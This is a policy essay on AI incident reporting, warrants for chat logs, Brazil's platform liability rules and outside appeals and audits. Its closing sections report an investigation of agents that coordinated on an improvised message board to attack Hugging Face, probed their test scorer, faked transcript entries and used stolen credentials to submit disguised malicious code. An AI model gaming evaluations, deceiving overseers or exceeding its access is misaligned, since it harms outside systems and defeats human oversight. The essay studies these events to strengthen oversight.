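A reporting system meant for learning has to protect the people who report, because a pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore had NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA mostly can't use the reports as grounds for penalties. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

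Copying NASA's aviation reporting system may not work for AI. The railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details. Hoefer notes that a candid report also shows what engineers knew and when, which would be as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Voluntary reports are therefore useful alongside a legal duty to report, but would be a weak substitute for it.

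A legal duty needs precise wording, because companies look for gaps. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies didn't report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. The terms "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" give a lawyer at least as much room to argue that an incident need not be reported.

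### Near misses, and who would read them

Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents harmed nobody and under 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harm. Suppose a fault in an agent's controls causes ten near misses a month, and one harmful incident for every 300 near misses. A government that receives only reports of harm would wait an average of two and a half years to learn of the fault. With near-miss reports, it could know within weeks. If near misses had to be reported, the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May might have come to light before the attack on Hugging Face.

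One objection to reporting incidents to governments is that they may receive more reports than they can handle. Axios reported in September 2026 that companies were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. That same month, New York's governor announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If developers sent the office 20,000 reports and each took half an hour to read, one person would need nearly five years to read them all. New York can charge large developers for the cost of running the office, so it could hire more people as reports increase. But more readers don't help much if most of the reports are trivial, as Amazon's million reports to the child-abuse tipline showed.

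Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but necessary in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor commissioned. They want lawmakers to state the purpose of each threshold and update it as the technology changes, replacing the measure altogether if needed. They also suggest that regulators could often act on incident reports with their existing powers.

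California followed this advice only in part. From 2027, a state department must review each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are still suitable. The required review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident", which did not cover Hugging Face.

### Graded reporting

A single threshold forces a choice between missing the warnings and drowning in them. It would be better to have several levels, with a different deadline and amount of detail for each:

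| Level | Events | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | People are in danger now, or an AI system is acting beyond its developer's control | 24 hours | A few sentences and a contact who answers day and night |
| Prompt | A death or serious injury linked to the system, or an agent that entered another organisation's systems or evaded monitoring | 72 hours | The facts so far, with a full account later |
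| Periodic | Near misses and lesser harm | Every three months | Totals by type, a one-line list of events, and details of the most instructive |

The Hugging Face attack would have needed an immediate notice if OpenAI had detected it while the agents were still online. The visa applications would have needed a prompt report. If the pharmacy assistant told 40 customers to double their dose and none of them did, that would go in the quarterly summary.

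A short first notice matters because the people who can explain an incident also have to stop it. Wei and Heim think such phased reports may suit severe AI incidents, and Arnold and Llerena propose something similar, with periodic reports for events that don't need a rapid response. The summaries wouldn't need a new routine, because California and New York already require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

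Suppose five developers have 20,000 reportable events a year between them, of which 20 are immediate and 200 prompt. An official spends a week on each immediate case, half a day on each prompt one and two days on each of the 20 summaries. That comes to 1,920 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

The weakness is that the developer chooses each event's level and will be tempted to put embarrassing events in the summary. The office could pick five events at random from each summary's list and ask for the full records. At half a day each, these 100 checks would take another 400 hours. If every developer had misgraded 3% of its listed events, the checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case in a year. Developers should be fined for hiding or misgrading events, but never for having a near miss. Wei and Heim found a consensus that companies and staff who report their own near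 misses shouldn't suffer for it.

Deadlines also need to account for slow detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. A 72-hour limit that starts when the company notices does not shorten the two months before that. Each report should therefore give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice, and officials should publish the typical gaps between them.

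After a serious incident, one developer could have to notify the European Union, the US federal government and three American states, each with its own form. For oil spills and railway accidents, the US Coast Guard runs a centre that takes one report and passes it to the right agencies. For AI, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

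### Open models and agents

All of this assumes the developer can see what its model does. If a pharmacy downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer has no logs and may never hear about a wrong dose. Anyone can also build an agent from such a model and give it a browser and a credit card.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that rules based on computing power miss risks from smaller models. It proposes considering how independently a system acts, where it operates and what tools it can use, and extending reporting to everyone in the supply chain. One of its examples is a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. An attacker could try this with a model trained using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

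They are right about the gap, but a duty on everyone who uses an open model would cover an enormous number of users, most of whom have never heard of the law. It would be more realistic to require only businesses that run an AI system for the public, in areas such as health, finance or child safety, to report serious harm to the regulator they already deal with. The pharmacy is also more likely than the developer to hear of the problem. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The pharmacy should also pass such reports to the model's developer, who can warn other businesses that use the model.

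### Passing a flaw to other developers

If a researcher shows one developer a jailbreak that also works on four rivals' models, neither California's nor New York's law has a procedure for telling the rivals. California may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York may send them to other government bodies. The yearly totals would arrive much too late to help the rivals. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but in this case it would leave the other four models exposed.

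Developers therefore need a separate route for flaws, through a coordinator they all trust. CERT/CC already does this for software. For a jailbreak, it could work like this:

1. The first developer confirms the flaw on its own model and removes anything that identifies the researcher or a user.
2. It sends the coordinator the prompts, the success rate and a harmless version of the test.
3. The coordinator passes the harmless version to a named security contact at each of the other developers.
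4. They run it and reply within a few days. Only those whose models fail receive the full method.
5. All the affected developers agree a date for publishing a general description, and the coordinator can move it forward if someone starts using the flaw.

The harmless version of the method might ask for a banned but trivial piece of text instead of instructions for a weapon. It won't always work, because a model's safeguards may differ between the two requests. For the worst flaws, the coordinator may have to give the full method to a few vetted people at every company. Wei and Heim warn that sharing details of security weaknesses carries its own risks. A leak is less likely if fewer people have the method, but each week of delay gives an attacker more time to find it independently.

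A company might also decide not to report a flaw that hurts its rivals more than itself. The coordinator can discourage this by sending early warnings only to developers that share their own findings, except where lives are at risk. Researchers should also be free to report directly to the coordinator, so that no single developer can conceal a flaw that affects the others.

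## Decisions that belong to a court

A developer can warn a rival about a jailbreak without anyone's permission, but it should need a court's approval to give a detective a user's conversations. Forcing a company to hand over private records is a power of the state, and a judge has to check how the state uses it. Courts should also decide whether an allegation is defamatory, because a developer can't determine that by testing its model. The same applies to steps that do lasting damage to a person's rights, such as giving a businessman the name of an anonymous critic. A judge can hear both sides of such a dispute and doesn't risk losing customers over the decision.

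### When police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, and to get one they must persuade a judge that they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime. They don't need a warrant if the owner agrees to the search. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave police a passcode and consented to a search of the phone. Police found that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

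Constitutional protection is less settled if police go to the AI company instead. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose their protection for some records they give to a business, such as bank deposit slips. But a chat history reveals much more than a deposit slip. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that people use AI models in place of search engines and as companions. EFF argues that police need a warrant for chat logs, just as they do for letters and emails.

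The Supreme Court seems to be moving in that direction. In *Chatrie* (2026), it held 6–3 that police had carried out a search when they obtained phone location data to place a suspect at a robbery, according to Best Lawyers. The ruling doesn't cover chats, but it makes the old argument about business records harder to use. Federal investigators have already sought a warrant for a user's ChatGPT history, in a case that became public in Maine in autumn 2025. A developer should insist on a warrant whenever police demand users' conversations.

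### The files nobody at Google had opened

In June 2015, Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that Google employees had earlier classed as child sexual abuse. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's files. Google sent them to NCMEC, which passed them on, also unopened, to a police task force in San Diego. An officer there looked at them without a warrant and described them in detail to a judge, who authorised a search of Wilson's email account. Police then searched his home and found thousands more images. He was sentenced to 11 years in prison.

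The Ninth Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), holding that the officer needed a warrant to open the attachments.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. If a private company searches something and gives police the results, police may look at what the company saw, but no further without a warrant. Two cases illustrate this limit. In one, FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder, and federal agents could lawfully look at the same bags. In the other, someone received a package of obscene films by mistake and read the labels on the boxes. The FBI needed a warrant to play the films because the recipient hadn't watched them.

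The judges thought Google's match was like a label. The officer could learn from it roughly what kind of abuse to expect, but not who was in the pictures or exactly what they showed. Google's employees had seen images from other people's accounts, but that didn't reduce Wilson's privacy in his own, just as police who find a document in one house can't simply enter another and take an identical copy.

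Other courts disagree. Two federal appeals courts had allowed similar searches, one because it accepted that Google's matching was highly reliable. A California court upheld the search of the same four images. Their position is reasonable for a well-run matching system, since the officer is very likely to find what the software predicted. It is much weaker for a classifier that flags a chat, because its flag is a guess about words that nobody has read.

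The officer might have got his warrant without looking at the images if his application had explained how Google screens them. Developers should therefore attach a short account of their detection method, including its measured error rate, to every referral based on software alone. The San Diego task force now gets a warrant before it opens files that no employee has viewed.

### What human review changes

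If a Google employee had opened the four attachments first, the officer could probably have looked at them without a warrant, but he would still have needed one for the rest of the mailbox. Similarly, if two employees at an AI developer read and report six threatening messages, police can read the same six but need a warrant for the rest of the account. The referral should list exactly which messages staff read, so that a court can later check that police read no others without a warrant.

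This reasoning applies only if the company searched on its own initiative. In a 1971 murder case, the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a rifle and clothes that the suspect's wife had given police, because she had acted of her own accord. If police had made her their agent, the Fourth Amendment would have applied to her search. A company that scans its users' files on government orders risks becoming a government agent, and a court could then exclude the evidence.

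In September 2025 a judge approved a settlement between the FTC, the state of Utah and Aylo, which runs Pornhub. Aylo agreed to pay $5 million and to take measures against abuse images and intimate videos published without consent. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), Pfefferkorn argues that the FTC has created a problem because the order makes monitoring compulsory, so people caught by Aylo's scans can challenge the evidence.

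The article's prediction in its headline that they "will walk free" goes too far, because prosecutors can argue that evidence from an unlawful search should still be admitted. In a later case, *United States v. Holmes*, prosecutors conceded that a search like Wilson's was unlawful but argued that the police had acted in good faith or would have found the evidence anyway, according to the Daily Journal. Still, lawmakers who want more reports of planned attacks should be wary of ordering AI developers to search for them. A detective who wants staff to search a particular account should bring a warrant, because a friendly request could also make the company a government agent.

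In an emergency, a company may give police the contents of messages without a warrant. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, allows this if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait. The company may refuse, even if police say the matter is urgent. A man's plan to shoot his manager on Friday fits this rule well, but a violent plan with no date fits less easily. A developer with a low threshold for referrals should therefore have its lawyers decide in advance how much staff may disclose in such cases.

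### Warrants that start with a question

A warrant normally names a suspect. In *Chatrie*, police had no suspect and asked for data on everyone near the scene. The chatbot equivalent would be a demand for the names of everyone who had asked about a certain poison. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about it in one week, police would get 12,000 names, nearly all of them students, novelists and worried parents.

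These people would lose their privacy without having done anything suspicious, and most would never learn of it, so they couldn't object. Stanford CIS (2025) considers such "reverse warrants" inherently overbroad. A judge's signature is necessary but may not be enough, so the developer should be ready to challenge the warrant on its users' behalf. Google has challenged some warrants based on search terms and has stopped storing Android users' location history.

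Deleting data is the most reliable protection, but a developer without logs can't find the other customers whom a pharmacy's assistant told to double their dose. The developer could keep full logs for a limited period, and keep them longer only for conversations connected to a report.

### Who decides what is illegal

Countries have three main ways to deal with a complaint about someone else's content:

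| Rule | Who judges the content first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removal after a court order | A judge | The harm continues while the case runs |
| Removal on notice | The company | Lawful material disappears |
| Mixed system | A judge for some disputes, the company for the rest | Arguments about which rule applies |

Under the Manila Principles, which civil society groups wrote as a model for lawmakers, a company should not have to restrict content until an independent judge has found it unlawful. The court's order should identify the content, give the evidence and, where relevant, state how long the restriction lasts. The Manila Principles' *General questions about intermediary liability* explains that a company's technical ability to remove content doesn't make it good at judging whether the content is illegal.

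Companies may still remove content that breaks their own published rules, if they let users appeal. For defamation and copyright, the groups also accept "notice and notice", which Canada uses for copyright. Under this system, the company forwards the complaint to the person who posted the material. This wouldn't work for a chatbot's answer, because the company receiving the complaint also produced the answer.

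Brazil used the first approach as its general rule for 11 years. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, a platform owed compensation for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Intimate images were an exception from the start, and platforms had to remove them on notice. Earlier court decisions also required platforms to act on copyright notices.

### Why Brazil changed its rule

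Two complaints led to the change. In one, a woman used Facebook's reporting tool to report a fake profile that insulted people in her name, but Facebook left it up until a judge ordered its removal. In the other, users of Orkut, a social network, created a group that called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable". Orkut refused to delete the group because it found no breach of the law or its rules. Both companies obeyed when a court ordered removal, so neither would have owed compensation under Article 19.

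On 26 June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Platforms can now owe compensation if they ignore a notice about a crime or other unlawful act, including a fake account. STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the court's own summary, lists several exceptions:

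- Offences against a person's honour, such as defamation, still require a court order. Once a judge has ruled on a statement, platforms must remove identical copies on notice.
- Email, private messaging and closed video meetings keep the old rule for private communications.
- For paid advertising and networks of bots, a platform can be liable without any notice, unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time.
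- For a list of very serious crimes, including terrorism, child abuse and encouraging suicide, platforms must act without waiting for a notice. They are liable under this rule only for a systemic failure, and a single post isn't enough.

The exception for honour matters most to journalists. Massaro and Reis (2025) point out in *From Shield to Scrutiny* that most of the lawsuits a Brazilian monitoring project classes as harassment of journalists rely on honour claims. If a notice alone were enough, a politician could get an investigation removed without facing its author in court.

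Massaro and Reis worry that the rest of the ruling will lead cautious platforms to remove too much, because "unlawful acts" is a very broad category and Brazil has thousands of judges who may interpret it differently. The court partly addressed this in June 2026. A platform that leaves content up after a careful review now escapes liability if it can show reasonable doubt about whether the content was illegal. American copyright law gives hosts much less reason to risk leaving content up. But the Brazilian court didn't set deadlines for removal or detailed requirements for a valid notice, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*.

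The ruling leaves it unclear how its rules apply to chatbots. The 2025 text listed "chatbot or robots" as examples of artificial distribution networks, and the court removed those words in 2026. The rules concern content that third parties generate, whereas a chatbot's answers come from the developer's own model. A developer therefore can't assume that the court-order rule for defamation protects it. The Manila Principles have the same gap, since they shield companies from liability only for content they had no part in modifying.

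Brazil's rules for platforms are still changing. Two government decrees in May 2026 added duties, and one sets shorter removal deadlines to protect women and restricts the use of AI in intimate content, according to the law firm BMA. The Supreme Court has scheduled another hearing on platforms' responsibility for 16 December 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF marca julgamento sobre responsabilidade de big techs para 16/12* (2026).

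### Are courts too slow?

The main objection to relying on judges is that it is too slow and expensive. The two leading cases seem to prove it. The fake-profile case was pending for almost a decade, and more than six years passed between Google's match and the ruling in *Wilson*.

These are extreme examples, because both cases went through appeals on new questions of law. The first court to hear the woman's case, a small-claims court, had the profile removed, and the later years of the case dealt with compensation and the constitution. A warrant is quicker still, since the judge hears only the police and can often decide the same day. Even so, the woman had to sue Facebook over a profile that its staff could have checked in minutes, and many people can't afford to sue or don't know how.

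Volume is the more serious problem. The table uses figures from earlier sections and assumes that a judge works 2,000 hours a year. The times per decision are guesses, and the one in the first row is generous.

| If judges decided every one of these | Number a year | Time for each | Full-time judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal requests to Google Search | Over 5 billion | 10 minutes | Over 400,000 |
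| Counter-notices on YouTube | 267,000 | 1 hour | About 130 |
| OpenAI's police referrals, at the latest quarterly rate | About 800 | 1 hour | Less than half of one |

No country could have a judge read every complaint. Courts could handle police demands and, with some extra money, the disputes that remain after a company has made a first decision. The volume of complaints therefore rules out sending everything to court first, but it doesn't justify making the company's decision final.

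### Acting first, with a judge afterwards

A company can act provisionally if waiting would cause irreparable damage. It preserves the evidence, and a judge later confirms or reverses the action. The Manila Principles similarly let a judge order removal in narrowly defined emergencies without first hearing the person who posted the content, but a hearing must follow as soon as practicable. Brazil's rules for the most serious crimes let the company act before any judge does. The user whose post was removed can ask a court to restore it, and either the user or the company can ask for a temporary order that keeps the post up, as Justice Toffoli sets out in *Proposta consolidada*.

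Any step a platform takes before a court rules has to be one that a judge can undo. A platform can hide a photograph for three days and then restore it, but if it gives a woman's conversations to her violent former husband, no court can reverse the disclosure.

It also matters who has to sue, because most people never go to court. In Brazil, a person whose post was removed has to sue and show that it was lawful to get it restored, and the platform pays no compensation even if they win. Under American copyright law, the complainant has to sue after a counter-notice, or the material goes back up. Whoever has to sue will usually lose by default, so the law should put that burden on the side that is more often wrong or better able to bear it.

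### A false accusation, an intimate image and a demand for logs

Suppose a chatbot tells users that a teacher was convicted of theft. The developer should first look for a source. If it finds none and the teacher denies the claim, the model has probably invented it, and the developer should stop the chatbot from repeating it at once. This doesn't require a court ruling, because nobody is defending the claim.

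If the chatbot is repeating a newspaper's report, the developer should wait for a judge to rule before suppressing the claim. Until then, it can have the model name the newspaper and mention the teacher's denial. The developer should also save the prompts, answers and model version, because the model may word its answer differently by the time the case reaches court. Brazil's rule about identical copies would be of little use here because the wording can change. An order against a chatbot should describe the false claim, and the developer should test whether the model still makes it in other words.

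With an intimate image, the developer or platform should hide the picture on receiving a plausible complaint, well within the 48 hours that American law allows. Even Brazil's old system didn't make victims wait for a judge. The company should keep one copy under tight access, along with the upload records, so that the victim can sue and the uploader can contest the removal. The uploader should have to go to court if the company's own review goes against them. The company shouldn't give either side the other's name or address without a court order. (Sexual images of children fall under separate rules on reporting and storage.)

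Suppose a detective emails to ask for everything a user has written in the past year. The developer should freeze a copy of the account and ask for a warrant. Freezing a copy does the user little harm, and the judge can limit the search to the relevant weeks. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel where lawyers thought courts may more readily accept narrow demands for chats than broad ones based on keywords. If the detective says the user is about to kill someone, the developer can check the recent messages and disclose those that bear on the danger. It should record who decided and why, and tell the user later if that is safe and lawful.

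A short rule for developers follows from these cases:

- **Act first** if delay could cause serious harm that can't be undone and a judge could reverse the action. Preserve the evidence, tell the people affected when it is safe, and set a date on which the measure ends unless someone renews it or goes to court.
- **Wait for a judge** before handing over private data, revealing someone's identity or suppressing a disputed claim about a matter of public interest.
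- **Disclose without waiting** only if someone's life or safety is in danger, and then only what the police need to prevent the harm.

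## Review and investigation by independent bodies

Few people who disagree with an AI developer's decision will get a court to review it, so someone else outside the company must be able to check its work. An outside body can hear one person's appeal, audit a random sample of decisions, or investigate how a serious incident happened. These jobs need different staff and powers. A reviewer who can judge a banned user's messages in an hour could not have worked out what happened in the break-in at Hugging Face.

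### Appeals inside and outside the company

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two chances to appeal. One is under Article 20, which requires the platform to reconsider its own decision. *EU Number of Appeals*, by Tumblr's owner Automattic, distinguishes appeals by users whose content or account it acted against from appeals by people whose reports it rejected. Tumblr already let users appeal actions against their content or account before the law required it. Appeals over rejected reports matter more for harm reporting, because a woman whose report about a stalker was dismissed may be in more danger than a user who was banned.

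Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has accredited. The body's ruling is only advisory, as the researcher Paddy Leerssen explained to Tech Policy Press (2025).

Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. If internal appeals arrived at a steady rate, there was roughly one outside dispute for every 23,000 internal appeals.

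These rights cover platforms that spread users' content to the public. If a developer bans someone over private conversations with a chatbot, that person may have neither right.

### Appeals Centre Europe

The busiest evidence on outside appeals comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that covers six social media platforms and is free for users. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision, which means ruling for the user because the platform didn't supply the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026:

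| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Most of the default decisions involve suspended accounts. By March 2026 users had sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. It received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of these. Most of the others ended in a default decision in the user's favour, which doesn't bind the platform and contains no finding that the suspension was wrong.

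Some platforms told the Centre they couldn't send content because they couldn't find it, although the user had supplied all the agreed details. Others sent only the text of the user's profile, or argued that bans for repeatedly sharing possible violations fall outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes.

Privacy would be the most respectable reason, since an account can contain other people's messages, but the Centre doesn't list it. The privacy problem also looks solvable. The newspaper Dawn reported that the Centre had complained about YouTube in particular, and YouTube has since finalised a data-sharing agreement and sent its first pieces of content.

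An AI developer could ask users who appeal a ban to let an outside reviewer see the relevant conversation. But a reporter who appeals the dismissal of her report about somebody else's account can't consent for that user. The reviewer would then have to read the conversation on the developer's premises and tell her only whether the developer must look at her report again.

### What an overturn rate measures

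The Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. As with disputes on YouTube, this isn't an error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest. Take two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions that users appeal | 2,000 | 2,000 |
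| Correct decisions that users appeal | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 50% |

Company B makes five times as many mistakes as Company A, but its users are less likely to appeal them, perhaps because it hides the appeal form. An appeals body that decided every appeal correctly would report the same figure for both companies.

The Centre's cases are far from a random sample. Three campaign groups against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,150 reviewed cases about content that platforms had left up. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of the groups' cases and, by subtraction, about 58% of the rest. Platforms also influenced which suspensions were reviewed, because the Centre could review only the few for which they sent the content. It overturned 35% of those. Platforms could have picked the cases they expected to win, but there is no evidence that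 they did.

Default decisions, made when a platform hasn't sent the content, can distort the total further. Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that over three-quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 rulings had gone against platforms, including default decisions. The later figure would be 88% if it included them too.

### An experiment with mazes

*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) tested whether an outside body would reduce wrongful removals. The experiment paired 148 students in a laboratory at Tilburg University. One student in each pair played the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. The other played the content creator and had 30 seconds to study the same maze. Half the mazes had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing content and "no" for keeping it, although nobody told the students this.

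The payoffs imitated notice and takedown:

- Both players start each round with 10 tokens, and a removal costs the creator 4.
- Each time the platform wrongly keeps content, its risk of losing everything it earned over five rounds rises by ten percentage points. Wrongful removal carries no such risk.
- The creator can object for 2 tokens. The objection gets through a quarter of the time, and the platform can still refuse to change its mind.
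- In half of the sessions, a creator whose objection failed could pay 5 more tokens to complain to an outside body. A creator who won got 8 tokens and had the removal reversed, at the platform's expense.

Without the outside body, a creator who objects can expect to lose tokens on average. Even if the platform always gave in when an objection got through, the creator would spend 2 tokens for a one-in-four chance of recovering 4. With the outside body, a creator who takes a complaint through every stage spends 7 tokens and gets back 12 by winning, so complaining is worthwhile if the creator is at least 58% sure of being right.

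| | Without the outside body | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's first decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Share of those errors that were wrongful removals | 72% | About half |
| Removals that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

The drop in wrong first decisions was small enough to be due to chance. The platforms' accuracy rose from 61% to 74% on easy mazes but did not improve on difficult ones. Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from creators who complained and won.

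That result was partly due to the experiment's design, because Fiala and Husovec programmed the outside body never to make a mistake. If it had erred in a fifth of its cases and everyone had behaved the same, a little over 70% of outcomes would have been correct, still a clear gain. A more serious limit is that the platforms in the experiment had to obey the outside body's decisions, which Article 21 doesn't require. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its more than 1,000 decisions for the three campaign groups.

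The game also had no player who suffers when harmful content stays up. For AI harm reports, a company that does nothing may be a bigger problem than one that removes too much. The rule that the company pays when it loses is worth copying, without the fee for complaining.

### Single cases and mass systems

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, doubts that appeals can correct a system that makes millions of decisions. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that critics wrongly picture moderation as a series of small court cases. The most important choices come earlier, when a company writes its rules, sets a classifier's threshold or decides how many reviewers to hire for a language. Reversing one decision on appeal changes none of these choices, and the people who appeal aren't typical of the people affected.

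The figures support her argument. The Centre reviewed the content in about 2,900 cases in a year, while Anthropic alone banned 1.45 million accounts in six months. Even if every ruling had been perfect and every platform had complied, hardly anyone would have noticed a difference.

Appeals can still help identify problems to investigate. The Slovak group digiQ brought the Centre posts attacking Roma, migrants and others, and the Centre found that 84% of those it reviewed broke the platforms' rules. Most were in Slovak, and automated filters had either missed them or never assessed them. This is the kind of early decision Douek has in mind, but it was discovered only because digiQ looked for it.

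An outside appeal can also help the person who brings it, even if it doesn't improve the system. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the Centre found that the post hadn't degraded anyone, and TikTok carried out the ruling. Knowing that 99% of decisions are correct would not have helped that user, or the woman whose report about a stalker a tired reviewer closed by mistake. A developer should therefore offer outside appeals to people who have lost something important, but shouldn't use the results to measure how well its system works.

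### What a sample audit adds

An audit can provide that measure, because the auditor also looks at decisions nobody contested. A developer can reread its own rejected reports, but it will be using its own idea of a mistake and can keep the result to itself. An outside auditor removes both problems if the developer can't influence the sample:

1. The developer gives every decision a number as it makes it, so that it can't quietly drop one later.
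2. The auditor draws numbers at random, with extra draws from rare but grave categories, such as threats that staff considered referring to the police and didn't.
3. The developer produces the complete files within a set time, with names removed.
4. Two reviewers judge each file without seeing the original decision.
5. The auditor publishes the error rate for each category, and the developer corrects the mistakes found.

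Auditors need a separate rule for missing files, as the Centre's experience with suspensions shows. Suppose an auditor requests the files on 400 bans and receives 380, and 12 of those 380 bans were wrong. The error rate for the full sample is 3% if all the missing bans were correct and 8% if they were all wrong. The auditor should publish both figures, so that withholding files makes the company look worse.

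This audit would take under 400 hours if two reviewers each spent half an hour on every file. If the lower rate of 3% held for all of Anthropic's 1.45 million bans, about 43,500 would have been wrong, compared with the 1,700 the company reversed on appeal. The 3% is hypothetical, and measuring the actual rate would require a sample like this one.

Audits are poor at explaining rare disasters. A random sample of 400 test runs would probably have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and finding one of them wouldn't have shown how they worked together.

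### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate that attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They originally had two days, but OpenAI, to its credit, invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

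The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

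The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the software scoring their test worked. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them.

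The investigation had serious limits, which METR sets out at length. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May, their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the company's safeguards and plans for repair. The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

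METR's investigators also had far too much material to read, so they handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was deliberately lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

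### How independent was it?

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from exceptions marked in the text. It also admits, with unusual honesty, that the risk of a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected its judgment during drafting and editing. That influence on reviewers is the best argument against relying on invitations for outside review.

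Critics have focused on investigators' personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials argue that the field is small and that former employees of AI developers are well suited to the work. Few other people could have made sense of the transcripts in six days. But disclosure and recusal take little effort, and a larger team would make it easier to replace an investigator with a conflict of interest.

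Publishing successive versions of a review would also help. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, it released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers of the Hugging Face investigation can't compare versions in this way.

### From invitations to duties

GovAI concluded in September 2026 that voluntary investigations had produced useful lessons but left important questions open. It made seven recommendations to lawmakers. The right-hand column applies them to the Hugging Face case:

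| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials might have heard of the irregular activity in May |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The agents were taking a test, not serving customers |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI wouldn't have chosen the dates and questions |
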